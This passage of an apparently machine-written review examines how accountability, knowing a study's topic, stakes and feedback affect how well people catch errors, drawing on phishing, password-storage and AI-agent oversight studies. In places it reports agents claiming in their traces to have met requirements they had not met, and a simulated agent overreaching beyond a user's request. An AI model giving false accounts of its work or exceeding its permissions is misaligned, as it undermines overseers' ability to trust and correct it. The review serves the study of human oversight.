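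*Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, by Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, examines how managers use advice from algorithms and from people. It notes that greater accountability often leads to more effort and better decisions, but that anticipating a third party's preferences can sometimes make decisions worse. An employee who expects to defend her decision might therefore spend longer looking for reasons to agree with her manager.

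Accountability could also lead people to reject good work. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interaction* (2022) concludes that people who use a system much more capable than themselves may intervene more than necessary and so worsen the overall result. It adds that observers such as managers may blame users for bad outcomes even when the users were right to trust the system. If a user expects blame for every error she approves but none for the time lost by rejecting correct work, she has good reason to reject anything doubtful. Doing so would increase both her detection rate and her false alarms.

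The hiring experiment could not reveal such a shift because participants had to choose exactly five applicants, half of the total, even if they became suspicious of every rating. A study of agent oversight would reveal it if participants made separate yes-or-no judgments and the researchers counted false alarms.

Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment that randomly assigns some people, but not others, to be accountable for an AI agent's work. The flight experiments support a cautious prediction that accountable users would open more traces. They give less reason to expect these users to catch many more errors, because a trace has no equivalent of the independent gauges in those experiments. For example, if a programmer found only the agent's own statement that the tests had passed, she could cite it in good faith to justify approving the change to her manager.

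## Knowing that the session is a test

When the mother from the museum example checks the agent's calculation for a researcher, she knows she is in a study. She may know what the study is about, such as whether people notice prices that an agent has guessed. She may also know that the researchers are scoring her skill rather than the agent's quality.

Each piece of knowledge could change her behavior differently. Knowing that she is in a study might make her more careful, because someone will see what she does, or less careful, because her own money is safe. If she knows the topic, she knows what to look for. Knowing that the researchers are scoring her gives her a reason to do well, but she also has to realize that a good score depends on finding the guessed price.

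Anthropic's testers all had the same information about their evaluation, so we can't tell how that information affected their low detection rate. Experiments on phishing and password storage varied what participants knew, but did not involve AI agents.

### Sorting emails with and without knowing the topic

Phishing emails imitate messages from banks, shops or employers to trick people into giving away passwords or money. In *Phishing for the Truth*, Parsons, McCormac and colleagues (2013) asked 117 people to play a role and manage 50 emails, some of them phishing. They told only half of the participants that the study was testing how well people identify phishing emails.

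The informed participants took longer over their decisions and handled the phishing emails significantly better. They had become better at telling phishing emails from genuine ones, not simply more inclined to call an email phishing.

Everyone in this experiment knew they were in a study, so the difference must come from something else the informed participants knew. Parsons and colleagues told only these participants that the study was about phishing, but the same announcement also revealed that it was a test of ability. Some may have tried harder because they were being tested, and others may have looked for phishing because it was on their minds.

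The gain in sensitivity matters because it means that participants are getting more information from the emails or using it better. In an invented example, a participant sees 20 phishing emails and 20 genuine ones. Without knowing the topic, she catches 12 of the phishing emails and wrongly rejects six genuine ones. After learning the topic, she catches 16. If she has only lowered her criterion, she should now reject 10 or 11 genuine emails, according to signal detection theory. If she still rejects only six, her sensitivity has risen from about 0.8 to 1.4.

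Researchers could correct for a lower criterion fairly easily by measuring sensitivity in the laboratory, working out the stricter criterion that suits ordinary use, and predicting how many errors people would catch there. This only works if sensitivity is the same in both settings. The phishing experiment gives good reason to doubt that, because an announcement about the topic was enough to raise sensitivity. In the mammogram study by Evans and colleagues, radiologists' sensitivity also appeared to be higher in the laboratory than in the clinic.

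Sensitivity can change this easily because it depends partly on how much evidence people collect. Someone who examines an email's subject line, sender address and links has more evidence than someone who reads only the subject line. A user who reads only an agent's final answer can't be very good at telling right answers from wrong ones, however expert she is. If a study's announcement leads her to open the trace, her sensitivity will rise without any change in her knowledge or eyesight.

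The two groups may also have been doing slightly different tasks. *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions*, another set of phishing experiments, separates deciding whether an email is phishing from deciding what to do with it. A participant who doesn't know the study is about phishing might delete a genuine email because it is boring, or keep a phishing email open because she wants to come back to it. She would then look worse at detecting phishing than she is. This could explain part of the difference between the groups, but it explains less well why informed participants took longer.

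Parsons, McCormac and colleagues (2015) discussed what appears to be the same experiment in *The design of phishing studies*. They warned that studies that directly ask people to identify phishing emails may not represent ordinary users, because they rarely get such a reminder in everyday life. Participants' performance also differed greatly between types of sender, so the benefit of knowing the study's topic might be larger or smaller with other emails.

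Greater expertise did not have the same effect as knowing the topic. Parsons and colleagues report that participants with formal training in information systems did worse overall than the others. This is a reason not to assume that researchers can be less careful about what they tell expert participants.

In *Vision*, a paper on the design of phishing research, Reithmaier, Thiel and colleagues add that people usually encounter phishing emails while distracted or busy with something else. They argue that announcing the topic makes participants more alert, so researchers may misinterpret the effects they find.

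These concerns apply to agents too, but the size of the effect may differ. Most people know that an email from a stranger may be dishonest, but a user has asked for the agent's answer, often from a product that has worked well for her. She may therefore start out less suspicious of the answer, so a study's announcement could change her behavior more than it would with email.

### Programmers who had to think of security themselves

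A series of experiments at the University of Bonn allows a rare comparison between people who knew they were in a study and people who did not. The researchers asked programmers to write the code that registers new users on a website. A website should store each password as a hash, a scrambled version that is easy to calculate from the password but hard to reverse, rather than as readable text. The researchers wanted to know whether programmers would think to do this without being asked.

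The participants wrote code rather than checking an agent's work, but they faced the same difficulty as many users of coding agents. They first had to realise that there was a danger, because the code could work perfectly while exposing every password.

*Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues, 2017) reports on 20 computer science students who imagined they were on a team building a social network. The researchers told half of them that the study was about secure password storage and asked them to store the passwords securely. They told the other half that the study was about how easy certain programming tools were to use. *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2018) extends the sample to 40 students, who each had up to eight hours in a laboratory and received €100.

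Only two of the 20 students who weren't asked to store the passwords securely tried to do so, and neither succeeded. One of them had secure storage working but accidentally deleted part of his code and handed in a version without it. Of the 20 students who were asked, 14 tried and 12 succeeded. The six who didn't try all blamed technical difficulties. Even when security was the stated purpose, students wanted to make the program work first.

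The students all knew they were in a study, so those told nothing about security may have assumed it didn't matter there. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, tested this by posing as a company. They set up a website for a sports photo service, claimed to have just lost their developer, and hired freelancers to finish the registration page. Only some of the job descriptions asked for secure password storage. The freelancers learned about the research only after handing in the work and being paid.

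The deception seems to have worked. When the researchers asked afterwards, only one of the 43 freelancers said he had suspected a study, partly because the task description was unusually detailed. The researchers excluded him from their statistical tests. An earlier trial was less convincing because it used the students' task about a university social network, which the freelancer took for a university exercise.

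In *Replication* (2020), Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues then repeated the experiment with freelancers who knew from the start that it was a study. The table combines the results of the series, counting only each freelancer's first submission.

| Participants | Knew it was a study | Secure without a request | Secure with a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 2017 and 2018 | Yes | 0 of 20 (0%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
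| Freelancers, 2019 | No | 4 of 21 (19%) | 13 of 21 (62%) |
| Freelancers, 2020 | Yes | 5 of 21 (24%) | 15 of 22 (68%) |

Asking for security had a large effect in all three groups. Among freelancers, it raised the share of secure solutions by 43 percentage points when they believed the job was real and by 44 points when they knew it was a study. The average of these two figures has a rough 95% confidence interval of 25 to 62 points.

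Freelancers who knew about the study did slightly better than those who did not, by five points without a request and six points with one. The same rough calculation gives an interval for the average difference from 13 points worse to 24 points better. The announcement therefore probably mattered much less than the request, but it could have had a moderate effect in either direction. Danilova and colleagues reasonably conclude only that the deception "did not have a large effect".

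The 2019 results also help answer the earlier question of whether an instruction to find errors is a demand characteristic. The freelancers who stored passwords securely when asked thought they were working for a client, so they could not have been trying to support a researcher's hypothesis. The request had about the same effect on people who knew about the study, so there is little reason to think that most of its effect in a laboratory comes from a wish to please the researchers.

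### What else differed between the freelancers

Between 2019 and 2020 the researchers changed how they recruited people as well as the announcement. In 2019 they searched for freelancers with suitable skills and offered them a job, whereas in 2020 freelancers applied to take part in the study. People who answer an advertisement for research may be more curious or conscientious than those who accept an ordinary job, or they may want easy money, so we can't say which way the change in recruitment would shift the results.

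The programming tools changed too. The 2019 freelancers all used JSF, which left them to write the password protection themselves, while the 2020 study also included Spring, which has a secure method built in. Among students who had a request, seven of ten succeeded with Spring and five of ten with JSF. That difference could easily be chance, but if Spring does help, it may have made the announcement look more beneficial than it was. Freelancers who knew about the study might even have done worse than the others if both groups had used the same tools.

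The 2019 result may exaggerate the benefit of asking freelancers for security. The researchers assigned freelancers to a job description before offering them the job, and some turned it down. When the description mentioned security, 25 of 51 freelancers accepted, compared with 23 of 32 when it did not. Freelancers who disliked security work may have refused the job that asked for it, in which case those who accepted would have been unusually capable. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the request had a similar effect on students, whom the researchers recruited with the same description and then assigned at random.

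Pay could also have mattered. In 2019 the researchers offered some freelancers €100 and others €200, but eventually paid everyone €200. Eleven of the 22 freelancers offered €200 stored passwords securely in their first version, compared with six of the 20 offered €100. The difference was not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect.

### Thinking of a danger and dealing with it

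Some of these "secure" solutions were weak. The researchers counted any kind of hash as secure, including MD5, the old algorithm that reviewers had to spot in the code review experiment. Five of the 13 freelancers who succeeded after a request in 2019 used MD5 without any additional protection.

Other freelancers tried to protect the passwords with a method that doesn't protect them. Several used Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse. One who added it later explained that the clear password was no longer visible. In the first version, 18 of the 21 freelancers with a request tried some form of protection, compared with seven of the 21 without one. The request led far more people to try, but five of the 18 attempts failed because of a misunderstanding that a request could not correct.

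Error checking may follow a similar pattern. Telling a user that a study is about security could lead her to ask how the agent stored the passwords. If the agent answers that it encoded them with Base64 and she thinks this is safe, she will still approve the code. Her session would count as a success in a study that measures checks but as a failure in one that measures detections.

A weaker cue than a request had no visible effect. The project files that the first 17 freelancers received in 2019 accidentally included references to two security libraries, which might have hinted to attentive programmers that security mattered. Of the freelancers who received these files, none stored the passwords securely unless asked to. This is mildly reassuring for researchers who worry that small details of their material will reveal a study's purpose.

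*Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers*, a review by Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith (2022), names the two kinds of concealment in this series. "Security deception" hides what the researchers want to observe, and "study deception" hides that there is a study. The password experiments suggest that an oversight researcher who can conceal only one of these should usually conceal the topic.

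The review also describes an experiment closer to oversight, in which researchers asked 44 freelancers to review a piece of code with insecure password storage. The results for security awareness and for asking about security were again similar. Reviewers of an agent's code may therefore need the same reminder as people who write code themselves, although the freelancers did not see an agent's confident summary of its own work.

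### Would the students have done better for an employer?

Of the 28 students who did not store the passwords securely, 15 said they would have done so for a real employer. If they were right, the laboratory setting made them less careful than usual, which would be a problem for laboratory research.

The freelancers' results cast considerable doubt on the students' view of themselves. The freelancers believed that a company would use their code and that real people would type in their passwords, but only four of the 21 who weren't asked to store the passwords securely did so. If the students had been right, and if freelancers behave as students would in a job, closer to half should have done so.

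Some of the students' other answers also make the excuse less convincing. Of the 14 who were asked to store the passwords securely and believed they had, nine said they would have done it without being asked. Yet only two of the 20 who were not asked had tried. Eight of those 20 did not know that passwords need hashing, and they would not have known it when working for an employer either. Freelancers also overestimated their own care. Thirty said they always store passwords securely even if nobody asks, but 14 of them had sent an insecure first version.

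But freelancers may not be suitable for testing a claim about employees. A freelancer with one small job may think that security is the client's responsibility, and several said the job description should have mentioned it. One asked for another €20 to add it. They could also expect the client to ask for corrections. Whenever a freelancer handed in code that stored readable passwords, the researchers asked for secure storage, and 12 of the 18 who received this message then used a hash. One called the extra work "a piece of cake" and added MD5 in ten minutes, so difficulty was evidently not his reason for leaving it out.

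A student imagining a job might picture a company with security rules and experienced colleagues who would complain about readable passwords. According to the 2022 review, company developers in a later study did choose more secure methods than the students and freelancers, but they also knew they were taking part in research. Their jobs may have taught them good habits that they kept in the study, or companies may hire people who already have those habits. The difference between the groups therefore doesn't show that the same person becomes more careful when the work is real. The company developers' behavior also still varied with whether anyone asked for security.

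The excuse is therefore probably false for most of the students who gave it, at least for freelance work. It may be true for a few, but there is no way to tell which ones from the series.

### When a study makes people less careful

These students raise a reasonable concern, even if most of them were making excuses. A participant who knows that no real person will use her code has less to lose by leaving a vulnerability in it. Naiakshina and colleagues accept that a lack of concern about passwords in a study might partly explain why so few students without a request submitted secure solutions. They say the same of students who had a request, since those students knew that a mistake would not endanger real data.

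Role play may also lower the detection rate. The participants in the phishing experiment were managing emails for a character, so clicking on a bad link would not have put their own money at risk. Both groups were playing a role, which makes the comparison between them fair, but both may have caught fewer phishing emails than they would have with their own money at stake. Telling participants the topic could raise the detection rate, while giving them a character to play could lower it. If these two effects happened to cancel out, an informed group might match the rate in ordinary use.

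Mentioning security has not always made a difference in experiments with ordinary users. Naiakshina and colleagues describe a study by Schechter and colleagues in which two groups played the part of people handling login details at a bank. One group's instructions emphasised security, but this had no significant effect. Fahl and colleagues compared the passwords people chose in a study with their real ones. It made no significant difference whether the instructions asked people to behave as they would in real life or did not mention passwords.

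Programmers may have responded more strongly because the request drew their attention to something they had not considered. People choosing a password are already thinking about passwords, but a programmer can finish building a registration page without thinking about what happens to the passwords afterwards. If so, telling participants the topic of an oversight study will change little when the interface already prompts them to approve a payment, but much more when the error is in a part of the work they would not normally think about.

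People might also perform differently in a laboratory because the place is unfamiliar. *Radiologist Self-training* compared radiologists who read mammogram test sets at workshops with others who read them at their own clinics. Across 562 readings by 335 radiologists, performance did not differ significantly overall between the two places. The radiologists were not randomly assigned, and the workshop readers had slightly more experience on average. But everyone knew they were reading a test set, so the study suggests that a familiar workplace does not by itself make a test feel like ordinary work. Running an experiment in participants' own offices may therefore not remove the effects of test framing.

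The best direct evidence that low stakes reduce checking of an agent's work still comes from participants' own statements. One programmer, for example, told Dissanayake and colleagues that he had put in less effort because the tasks felt unimportant. Such statements deserve some weight because admitting to low effort is unflattering. But the students' excuse was also that they had put little effort into a study, and it let them explain a mistake without admitting that they had overlooked something.

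### How test framing and low stakes combine

The inequality from the section on accountability helps to explain how a study could make the same person more careful about one task and less careful about another. A review is worth her time when

p × d × L + B > c

L is the loss from missing an error, and B is what she gains when others can see that she checked. She often has only L as a reason to check in ordinary use, and only B in a laboratory that pays a flat fee.

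Suppose, using invented figures, that B is worth four minutes of a participant's time, she expects 10% of an agent's outputs to be wrong, and checking reveals 70% of errors. If choosing the wrong museum pass would be as bad for her as losing 20 minutes, checking at home is worth only 0.1 × 0.7 × 20 = 1.4 minutes to her, so she would skip a three-minute check at home but do it in the laboratory. If the agent is instead changing her company's billing program and a mistake would lose her ten hours, checking is worth 42 minutes at work, but she might still stop after four in the laboratory.

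A study is therefore most likely to exaggerate checking when ordinary mistakes do little harm and people would otherwise accept the agent's work without opening the trace. It is most likely to understate checking when mistakes in ordinary use would seriously harm users, and the study removes that risk without giving them another strong reason to be careful. If a user knows that researchers are scoring her, B would increase, making exaggeration more likely and understatement less likely.

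However, high stakes only help with dangers people have thought of. The freelancers in 2019 thought that real users' passwords depended on their code, but most did not protect the passwords until someone asked. In the inequality, a person who has never thought of an error behaves as if p were zero, so the size of L makes no difference. Telling her a study's topic can make her check for that error even if she has nothing to lose.

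People who let an agent work on a live project probably know that it could delete their files. They may watch for deletions more closely there than in a laboratory, where the files belong to the researchers. If the agent writes a registration page that stores passwords in readable form, they may overlook the flaw in both settings, unless the researchers have told them that the study is about security.

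## What participants in AI agent studies were told and what they caught

Most of the evidence on instructions, payment and test framing comes from studies of people checking gauges, emails or other people's code. There are fewer studies of people checking an AI agent's work, and these differ in their instructions, how much of the work was wrong, and whether participants found out what they had missed.

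Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. Dissanayake and colleagues asked 36 people to do programming tasks with a coding agent. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 22 people supervise an agent on websites with dark patterns, which are designs that trick or pressure users into choices they would not otherwise make.

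| Study | Instruction | Share of work that was wrong | Pay | Feedback | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, first study | Run three set tasks and one of your own | Not reported for the agent alone | Not reported | Not reported | 3 of 6 people noticed an estimated price | Not reported |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, second study | Decide whether the output is correct | Two-thirds | Not reported | Not reported | 39%, 52% or 65%, depending on the display | 8%, 17% or 0% |
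| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | Decide whether the output is correct | Half | Not reported | Not reported | 13 of 24 with each display | 2 of 24 or 0 of 24 |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Build a feature with the agent; passing the checks does not guarantee correct code | One-third silently wrong, one-third visibly wrong | Paid, amount not reported | Results after the first round | Fixed 10 of 36 silent defects, then 18 of 35 | Not reported |
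| Tang and colleagues | Supervise an agent doing everyday web tasks; no mention of dark patterns | A dark pattern on every website | $25 an hour | Not reported | Avoided 25% to 100%, depending on the pattern | Not reported |

None of these studies gave an instruction to some participants and withheld it from others, so comparing the rows can't isolate the effect of the instructions. The results also measure different outcomes, since a person may notice an error but not fix it, or avoid a dark pattern without realizing it was there.

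### Three studies of one browser agent

In the first study, the researchers did not ask participants to look for errors. Participants thought aloud while running three agent tasks at the same time: putting a pizza in an online shopping cart, collecting tuna recipes in a file, and working out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Among the attempts that reached an answer, 1 of 9 was wrong for the pizza task, 5 of 10 for the recipes and 10 of 12 for the aquarium passes. Participants had the chance to step in before the final answers, so these counts reflect both the agent's mistakes and participants' failure to correct them.

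Three of the six people whose agent estimated the child's aquarium price noticed that it had done so, but none of the three reached the correct answer. The participant whose pizza order was wrong read and believed the agent's log, which recorded three items added to the cart, but the cart held only two.

Some participants noticed a problem and let it pass. One saw that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and thought this was probably good enough. Another saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway. If a form had asked them "Is this result correct?", both might well have answered "no". The question makes people report faults they would tolerate in their own tasks, so it can raise the detection rate even if they don't check more carefully.

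In the second study, the researchers told participants that their job was to decide whether each output was correct. Participants imagined that they had set the tasks themselves and were coming back to finished results. They saw three results with each of three new displays, and two of the three results in each display were wrong. The displays were a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions.

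The detection rates represent nine of 23 judgments with the flowchart, 12 of 23 with the linked text and 15 of 23 with the checklist. The researchers used different tasks for each display, so the flowchart may have scored lowest because its tasks had the hardest errors. The rates also include some answers in which participants said they had insufficient information, because the researchers counted that answer as right for some tasks.

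When participants used the flowchart, they spent an average of seven minutes on each wrong result and still accepted most of them. Six of the 12 participants justified accepting a wrong result by saying that the agent's process seemed reasonable. They had followed the instruction to judge correctness, but they judged the plan and overlooked the agent's mistakes in carrying it out. A stronger instruction to be careful might only have made them study the plan for longer.

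The third study used new participants and made half the outputs wrong. Participants judged four outputs with the ordinary trace and four with a new interface, which linked a checklist to the relevant lines and screenshots. Overall accuracy was 73% with the ordinary trace and 77% with the new interface, which looks like a slight improvement in finding errors.

The published averages imply that participants caught no more errors with the new interface than with the ordinary trace, 13 of the 24 wrong outputs with each. The whole difference in accuracy came from correct outputs, of which they rejected two with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface. They found errors faster with the new interface, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But they were more confident when they missed an error, rating their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. The checklist may have contributed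 to this, because the researchers ticked off any requirement the agent claimed in its trace to have met, even if the claim was false.

Participants could use a web browser without restriction, and many redid the task themselves. That is reasonable in a study, but it defeats the purpose of using an agent. Several said they would not put in this much effort in daily life, so they would probably catch fewer of the same errors there. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that redoing the tasks may also have hidden a difference between the displays, since people who work out the answer themselves have little need for the trace.

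### Why the three results look alike

People caught about half of the errors in each study (three of six estimated prices, 36 of 69 wrong outputs and 26 of 48), whether or not they were told to judge correctness. These similar rates are not enough to conclude that the instruction made no difference.

The first figure is far too uncertain for that. Only three of six people succeeded, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 88%. The figure also covers only one kind of error, in a task where most attempts went wrong, while the later figures average over many tasks. Some of the errors in those tasks may have been much harder to see than a guessed price.

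The studies also differed in most other ways. In the first study, people operated a live agent and could revise its plan or their own goals. In the later studies, they judged finished work on questions the researchers had chosen. Eight of the 12 people in the second study had already taken part in the first, so they knew the system and may have remembered its failures. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o in the second study and the newer GPT-5 in the third, so its mistakes may have differed. The third study also removed the "insufficient information" option and added the five-minute timer.

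The instruction could therefore have helped considerably even if harder errors or less familiar participants lowered the detection rate. To test this, researchers would have to show the same finished traces to two groups and ask only one to judge correctness.

These participants seldom objected to correct outputs, although an instruction to judge correctness might make people object too readily, particularly when so many outputs are wrong. Across the second and third studies, they misjudged only five of 84 correct outputs but accepted nearly half of the wrong ones.

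Signal detection theory gives a rough estimate of how many errors participants expected. With the ordinary trace in the third study, they caught 54% of the errors and wrongly flagged 8% of the correct outputs. Under the same assumptions as in the earlier examples, and with equal payoffs for every kind of answer, we would expect these rates from someone who thought a little over a quarter of the outputs were wrong, when half actually were. Participants may have kept some of the trust they would place in a working product, and without feedback they had little reason to revise it. However, two false alarms are too few for a precise estimate, and participants who never reached the relevant screenshot would have missed the error whatever they expected.

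Unless researchers announce the error rate or give feedback, participants have to infer it from the errors they notice, so they may not expect a high rate even when the material has one.

### Programmers who saw their results

Dissanayake and colleagues told their participants more, warning them about the limits of the automatic checks. This warning was more useful than a general reminder that AI makes mistakes, because it identified evidence they should not rely on.

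Each participant did two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent's first attempt was correct on one task, silently wrong on another and visibly wrong on the third. The visibly wrong attempt failed the automatic checks, and a comment described the problem. The table compares what happened to the silent defects before and after participants saw their first-round results.

| Stage reached | First round, 36 attempts | Second round, 35 attempts |
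|---|---|---|
| Did some extra checking | 33 | 32 |
| Examined a risk that the requirements raised | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed the defect | 10 | 18 |

Participants did about as much extra checking as in the first round, but they recognised 54% of the defects, up from 31%. They more often produced evidence that revealed a defect, and they failed to understand such evidence in one of 20 attempts, compared with four of 15 before. These two improvements contributed about equally. Producing such evidence more often would alone have raised the share of defects recognised to about 42%, and understanding it better would alone have raised it to about 40%.

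Differences between tasks are unlikely to explain the change. Some defects were much harder to fix than others. Nine of 12 people fixed the billing program that ignored refunds, but only one of 12 fixed a program that wrongly merged back-to-back classes. But the researchers balanced the order of the two task sets, and participants fixed almost the same share of silent defects in each (14 of 36 and 14 of 35). The improvements in recognising and fixing defects remained significant after the researchers adjusted for the task.

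The remaining explanations are learning and suspicion. Participants whose programs failed on unusual inputs may have learned to test such inputs, which they could also do in their own work. They may also have concluded that the researchers were planting faults, which might have made them more careful only for the rest of the session. The feedback could easily have had both effects. The participant who suspected "a trap in the questions" said so after failing a task they had expected to pass.

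The steady rate of extra checking is only weak evidence against suspicion. Suspicious people should check more, but the rate was already too high to rise much. Participants' confidence ratings are slightly better evidence. On a five-point scale, the ratings for silent-defect tasks were 4.17 in the first round and 4.09 in the second. We might expect a larger drop if participants had come to distrust the agent's code in general, although someone who distrusts the code and then tests it thoroughly can also end up confident.

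False alarms would have helped settle the question. Suspicion should have made participants more likely to "repair" correct code in the second round, whereas only learning to choose better tests should not have. Dissanayake and colleagues do not report such repairs. Learning probably explains a good part of the improvement, because a participant who suspected a trap still had to think of an input that would expose it. Suspicion could more easily explain why people stopped overlooking evidence already on their screens.

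Both explanations depend on feedback that users rarely receive. The first-round figure of 28% is therefore a better guide than the second-round 51% to what people catch when nobody tells them what they missed. First-round participants had already been warned about the checks and faced a high rate of errors, which would tend to raise detection, but the low stakes may have reduced some participants' effort.

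Participants who often gave AI tools multi-step tasks fixed silent defects about as often as those who seldom did. Python skill mattered more, with success rates of 17% among the six beginners and 57% among the seven advanced programmers. Regular users of agents may therefore be no better prepared for such a study than newcomers, though a moderate difference could easily go undetected in a sample of 36.

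### Does a visible failure make people more alert?

Participants fixed the silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after the visible failure, but in only one of 11 when a correct task came between them. Dissanayake and colleagues tentatively suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful for a short time and that a single success is enough to undo this.

A third group makes that explanation less convincing. Participants who met the silent defect before the visible failure in each round fixed about 39% of the silent defects. If alertness simply faded after a correct task, the rate should have fallen back to roughly 39%, not to 9%. Perhaps success after a failure makes people more complacent than they were at first, but 11 attempts by six people are too few to show this. Those six may also have been weaker programmers. The difference remained significant after the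 researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but that adjustment does not account for differences between the people.

The two groups' figures add up to 13 of 35 defects fixed after a visible failure, or 37%, but the paper reports an overall rate of 40%, which would be 14 of 35.

In the spacecraft experiment by Manzey and colleagues, by contrast, students who had seen the aid fail continued to check it more thoroughly through as many as 20 correct diagnoses. The programmers may have learned less from the failure they saw because automatic checks caught it for them, so they could reasonably conclude that the checks worked. The spacecraft students learned that the aid itself could give them a wrong diagnosis.

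If alertness fades this quickly, the spacing of errors matters as well as their number. Study participants would catch a subtle error more often if it came immediately after an obvious one than if several correct outputs separated the two. A user whose agent seldom fails would usually encounter errors separated by correct outputs.

### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

Tang and colleagues did not tell participants that the study was about dark patterns, so that people would behave naturally. Each person did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, on eight others. Each website contained one of 16 dark patterns, such as a pre-ticked box or a claim that an item was about to sell out.

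Supervisors watched a recording of the agent rather than controlling it. Letting the video play counted as approval of what the agent was doing, and skipping the task counted as an objection. After every task, they reported whether they had noticed manipulative design and what it was like, then explained their decisions in an interview.

These questions gave participants a strong clue to the study's purpose. Someone who has just answered questions about deceptive design will probably look for it on the next website, and each participant went through this 16 times. The researchers balanced the order of the tasks and the two conditions, so the comparison between working alone and supervising should be fairly sound. But the rates themselves could be higher than among people who didn't know what the study was about.

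*SusBench* (2025) used a more effective form of concealment. Participants performed tasks on websites to which the researchers had added dark patterns. Before revealing the study's true purpose at the end, the researchers asked whether participants had noticed anything unusual, and four people (13.8%) said they suspected that the patterns were part of the study. The participants were using the websites themselves instead of supervising an agent, but the same method would suit an oversight study.

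Supervising an agent appeared to help people avoid manipulation in the study by Tang and colleagues. Across the 16 patterns, people avoided an average of 72% of the manipulations when working alone and 85% when supervising Operator. Tang and colleagues report in the text that supervision improved avoidance in 14 of 16 tasks, but their published rates were higher with supervision in ten, equal in four and lower in two. The largest gain was for harmful default settings, which people avoided 33% of the time when working alone and 80% of the time when supervising.

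Participants avoided dark patterns more often while supervising than while working alone, but they were somewhat less aware of them. When asked whether they had noticed one, they said "no" 66% of the time after supervising and 59% of the time after working alone.

Participants avoided dark patterns partly because they often stopped the task when the agent did something they did not like. For example, a supervisor might end the task because the agent failed to scroll through the terms and conditions, without having seen what was in them, and this counted as avoiding the manipulation. Operator also accounted for some of the avoidance, because the researchers had chosen it as the agent that avoided the most dark patterns on its own.

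Participants lost almost nothing by objecting. A person who needs trash bags has to find another way to buy them if she stops the agent, but a participant only had to move on to the next video. Stopping was also never a mistake, because every website contained a manipulation. Including some honest websites could have shown whether supervisors were responding to dark patterns or simply objecting more often.

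Supervisors missed many of the patterns that looked like normal practice. They avoided forced registration, where a website makes people create an account, 25% of the time, compared with 40% when working alone. They avoided hidden information 33% of the time. One participant remarked that some websites require an account before people can post, so this person may have seen the demand and not considered it wrong. With about 11 people for each pattern and condition, the difference between 25% and 40% could easily be due to chance.

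Supervisors also tended to look only where the agent looked. Several focused on the product it had selected and overlooked manipulative claims about the others. Telling them the study was about dark patterns might have made them look more widely, but some would still have struggled to follow what the agent was doing. Eight people described switching back and forth between its written plan and its actions on the screen, and often missing actions as a result.

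### Error hunts, warnings and permission prompts

The task varies widely across other recent studies of agents, with an open search for errors at one extreme. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), eight machine-learning researchers looked for mistakes in a research paper that an agent had written. The experimenters had inserted 36 errors into it, and half of the participants had help from an AI auditor. This is a reasonable way to test the auditor, because both groups read the same paper. But a scientist who finds several mistakes in a few pages will expect more, so her detection rate would be weak evidence of how carefully she reads an agent's paper when she only wants to use its results.

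An interface can also warn participants about possible errors. *MUSE* (2026) describes a tool that flags suspicious steps by AI systems for data science. Participants succeeded in 90% of tasks with either of two versions that gave such warnings, and in 50% with a version that did not explicitly warn them about the agent's mistakes. The warnings appeared during the work and pointed to something specific, unlike a researcher's general reminder to be careful. But participants seldom acted on warnings about how the agent had interpreted the subject matter or the structure of the data.

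The wording of a permission prompt may favour approval or refusal. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment with a simulated agent that went beyond what the user had asked for. The researchers worded each prompt to describe the action without recommending approval. They measured whether participants blocked the unwanted actions and whether they completed the ones the task required. A participant who refused everything would block every unwanted action but fail to finish her task, as she would in ordinary use.

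In Anthropic's study of its coding agent, 13.6% of testers refused a planted dangerous command. The error was less obvious than those in an error hunt, and the testers had no particular reason to expect a dangerous prompt among the harmless ones. This may help explain why they caught so much less than the participants who judged outputs from Magentic-UI, but the tasks, people and errors were too different for the gap to measure the effect of the instruction.

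### How people oversee agents in ordinary use

Much less is known about what people do when no researcher has set the task. The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2025 rarely watched their agents work, and most never deliberately read the agent's reasoning. They checked more after the agent had finished, but often only by skimming its summary or confirming that its plan looked right. Some trusted the agent most with work they knew little about, such as code that used an unfamiliar software library.

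The developers' habits varied with the purpose of the code. One read and approved every line of serious software, because colleagues would make decisions in meetings that relied on that developer knowing exactly how it worked. This is process accountability in ordinary work, and it seems to have produced far more checking than most laboratory instructions do. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype whose design did not matter, so no single laboratory detection rate could represent both developers.

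The developers also did a good deal of oversight before the agent had produced anything to check. They divided large jobs into small pieces, worked out plans with the agent and listed actions it must never take. Someone who has done this knows what the result should look like and may quickly notice when it differs. Studies that present a finished trace of someone else's task remove this advantage, so they may understate how well experienced users catch some errors. However, 12 of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the interviewers, and they mostly gave agents small tasks, which may be why they saw little need to watch the agents.

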